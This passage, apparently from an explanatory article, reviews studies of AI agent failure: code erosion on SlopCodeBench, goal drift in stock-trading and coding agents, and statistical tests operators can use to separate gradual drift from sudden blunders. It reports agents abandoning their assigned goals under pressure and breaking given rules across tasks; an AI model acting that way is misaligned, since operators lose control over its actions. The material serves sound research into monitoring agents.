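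Other agent failures can be just as quick. In the AFTraj-2K collection, most failed trajectories ended within three steps of when the failure began.

### Code gets worse more gradually

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems that grow in stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. The agent starts each checkpoint without its earlier conversation but has to build on its own earlier code.

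The researchers measured two kinds of decline. The first, *erosion*, is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complicated. They use a standard measure called cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Each function then gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a weight of 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each, they also weigh 200 in total, so erosion is 50%.

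The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. On average, erosion rose by 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint and verbosity by 1.4. These increases are small compared with the differences between programs, which had standard deviations of 20 points for erosion and 18 for verbosity. Erosion drifts by about an eighth of a standard deviation per step, compared with a quarter for the purchasing agent. Someone who saw only one version of a program would have little idea whether it had got worse. Comparing a program with its own first version should work better, because much of the variation probably comes from differences between problems. Over eight checkpoints, the average increase in erosion adds up to about 18 points.

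Instructions to write cleaner code improved the agents' initial code much more than they slowed its decline. The code started out less eroded and less verbose, but its quality still worsened by about 1.3 points per checkpoint on average. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over time when its instructions listed specific bad habits to avoid.

The increase in verbosity came almost entirely from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. A check could recognise most wasteful patterns from the new lines alone, but to find duplication it would have to compare them with the rest of the program.

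#### One function over eight checkpoints

The clearest single case is Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge. The main function's complexity increased at every checkpoint, from 13 at the first to 92 at the eighth, and its length grew from 38 lines to 240. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which handled each of seven options in a separate pair of nearly identical branches.

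This is slow accumulation, but a memoryless check, such as a fixed limit of 10 on the current file, would still have flagged the function at the first checkpoint. A rule that only limited growth since the previous checkpoint might have missed it, because the average increase was about 11.

The fixed limit would also raise many false alarms. Agents' programs began with an average of 3.6 functions that had a complexity of at least 10. In human-written projects, functions above the limit account for about a third of the total weight. Because so many programs would trigger the alarm, it would be of little use for predicting which ones will deteriorate.

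#### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues made the same measurements on 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 saved versions from the history of each:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Typical change in erosion per version | +2.6 points | +0.5 points |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
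| Typical change in verbosity per version | +1.4 points | +0.2 points |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Erosion rose in just over half of the human projects, so it had no consistent direction there. Verbosity usually rose in both groups, but much faster in the agents' code. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while one saved version of a large project may change very little.

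These results are better evidence of slow drift than anything in DELEGATE-52, but they have two gaps. First, a single bad rewrite could account for all of the increase between the first and last checkpoints. Apart from the forge example, the published results don't distinguish this from a steady rise. Second, it isn't clear how much harm the decline did. Erosion was almost unrelated to whether the agent passed the next checkpoint's tests (a correlation of −0.02) and only weakly related to the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). Program length predicted that cost much better (0.50).

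### Agents that abandon their goals

In both benchmarks, the agent starts each task without its earlier conversation, so its messages from earlier tasks can't cause it to drift. Two studies of goal drift, however, kept the earlier steps in the agent's input.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a stock-trading simulation much like the one in Menon and colleagues' study of inherited drift. The agents had to pursue either profit or low emissions while under pressure from emails and news articles to pursue the other. To get a drift score, the researchers took the share of the budget that an agent invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure and subtracted the share it invested that way under pressure. They averaged this score over 20 runs.

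Because the score covers all steps so far, even a sudden switch looks gradual. Suppose an agent has the same budget at each of 30 steps, follows its goal perfectly for 15, and then abandons it completely. Its score is 0 at step 15, 0.25 at step 20, 0.4 at step 25 and 0.5 at step 30. An agent that moved steadily from full compliance to none and an agent that put half its money in the wrong stocks from the beginning would also finish at 0.5.

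When the goal was profit and the instructions stated it only briefly, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini finished with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, which fit any of these patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o finished above 0.9, meaning less than a tenth of their budget went into the right stocks, so they can't have drifted slowly over the 30 steps. They must have abandoned the goal almost immediately in most runs, and a check on their first few purchases could have caught this.

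Some agents went through an intermediate stage. In one published transcript, an agent told to minimise emissions and ignore profit planned to split its quarterly budget equally between low-emission and high-emission stocks. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku described its strategy as moving from a strict environmental focus to a "more balanced approach" and finally to pure profit. A model's account of its own history is weak evidence, but it suggests a change in stages. A per-step check would detect even the intermediate stage, since spending half the budget on high-emission stocks plainly breaks the instructions.

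In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models rules to follow during twelve programming tasks. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while comments in the code urged the agent to check again for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs.

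That average, which also looks like slow drift, would look the same if every run switched abruptly to breaking the rule, each at a different task. At each task the agent either follows the rule or breaks it, so there are no small violations to add up. In the same experiment, one run of Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule at every task and the other nine never did, so the average violation rate was 10% throughout, though no run had that rate.

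Saebo and colleagues detected violations with a memoryless check, which searched the agent's new code for a particular function call. The chance of a violation increased over time, and this check could catch the first one whenever it occurred. A check with memory could warn an operator before the first violation, if the agent's earlier behaviour gave any sign of it.

Researchers still commonly describe goal drift as slow. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions" and proposes training a second agent to detect and correct it. That description may be right for many tasks, but neither of these studies establishes it.

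The four experiments all used models released before mid-2026, and newer models may already give different results. On DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues measured a final score of 14.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 71.5 for its GPT 5.4, using versions released 16 months apart. Operators therefore need a way to find out how their own agents fail.

### How to tell the patterns apart

The simplest method is to plot the total deviation of each trajectory separately. The total rises roughly in a line when an agent drifts, while a blunder makes it jump. The plot should also mark any change of instructions, since an agent may be right to switch at once, as models from the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families did in one test by Menon and colleagues.

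An operator can also measure how much of the loss comes from the largest steps, but must allow for ordinary scatter. The drifting purchasing agent's 20 most expensive orders are together about €460 over target, nearly half of its expected €1,000 overspend, even though the drift is the same in every order. But a healthy agent's 20 most expensive orders are also about €410 over. The drift adds only the other €50, or 5% of the €1,000, as expected for 5% of the orders.

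The operator can check whether timing matters by comparing the real trajectory with versions whose steps are shuffled. One suitable measure is the average deviation in the second half minus the average in the first. The operator calculates this for the real order and for each of 1,000 shuffles. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the agent probably got worse over time.

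Four agents that each overspend by an expected €1,000 over 400 orders would give these results:

| Agent | Share of the loss in the 20 most expensive orders, after allowing for scatter | Second-half average minus first-half average | Stands out from shuffled versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2.50 over on every order | 5% | about €0 | No |
| Overspend rises evenly from €0 to €5 | 5% | €2.50 | In about four trajectories out of five |
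| On target for 200 orders, then €5 over | 6% | €5 | Almost always |
| One order €1,000 over | 98% | €5 higher or lower | No |

Shuffling can't reveal steady drift, because an agent that is equally biased throughout looks the same in any order. It doesn't flag the single blunder either, since every shuffled version contains the same €1,000 order. The share of the loss in the largest orders separates these two cases. That share hardly distinguishes a slow rise from a switch to a slightly higher price, so for those the operator has to look at when the change happened. When trajectories are much shorter, such as the ten round trips in DELEGATE-52, one run has too little data for the shuffling test. The operator can instead average the difference over many runs and shuffle the steps within each.

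Even a clear trend may come from the tasks rather than the agent if the harder tasks come last. Saebo and colleagues randomised the order of the twelve tasks for each run, so harder later tasks can't explain why GPT-5 mini broke its rule more often as it went on. But the pressure from the code comments also accumulated over the run, so randomising the order doesn't show whether the agent would have drifted without that pressure. SlopCodeBench couldn't randomise the order because each checkpoint builds on the one before.
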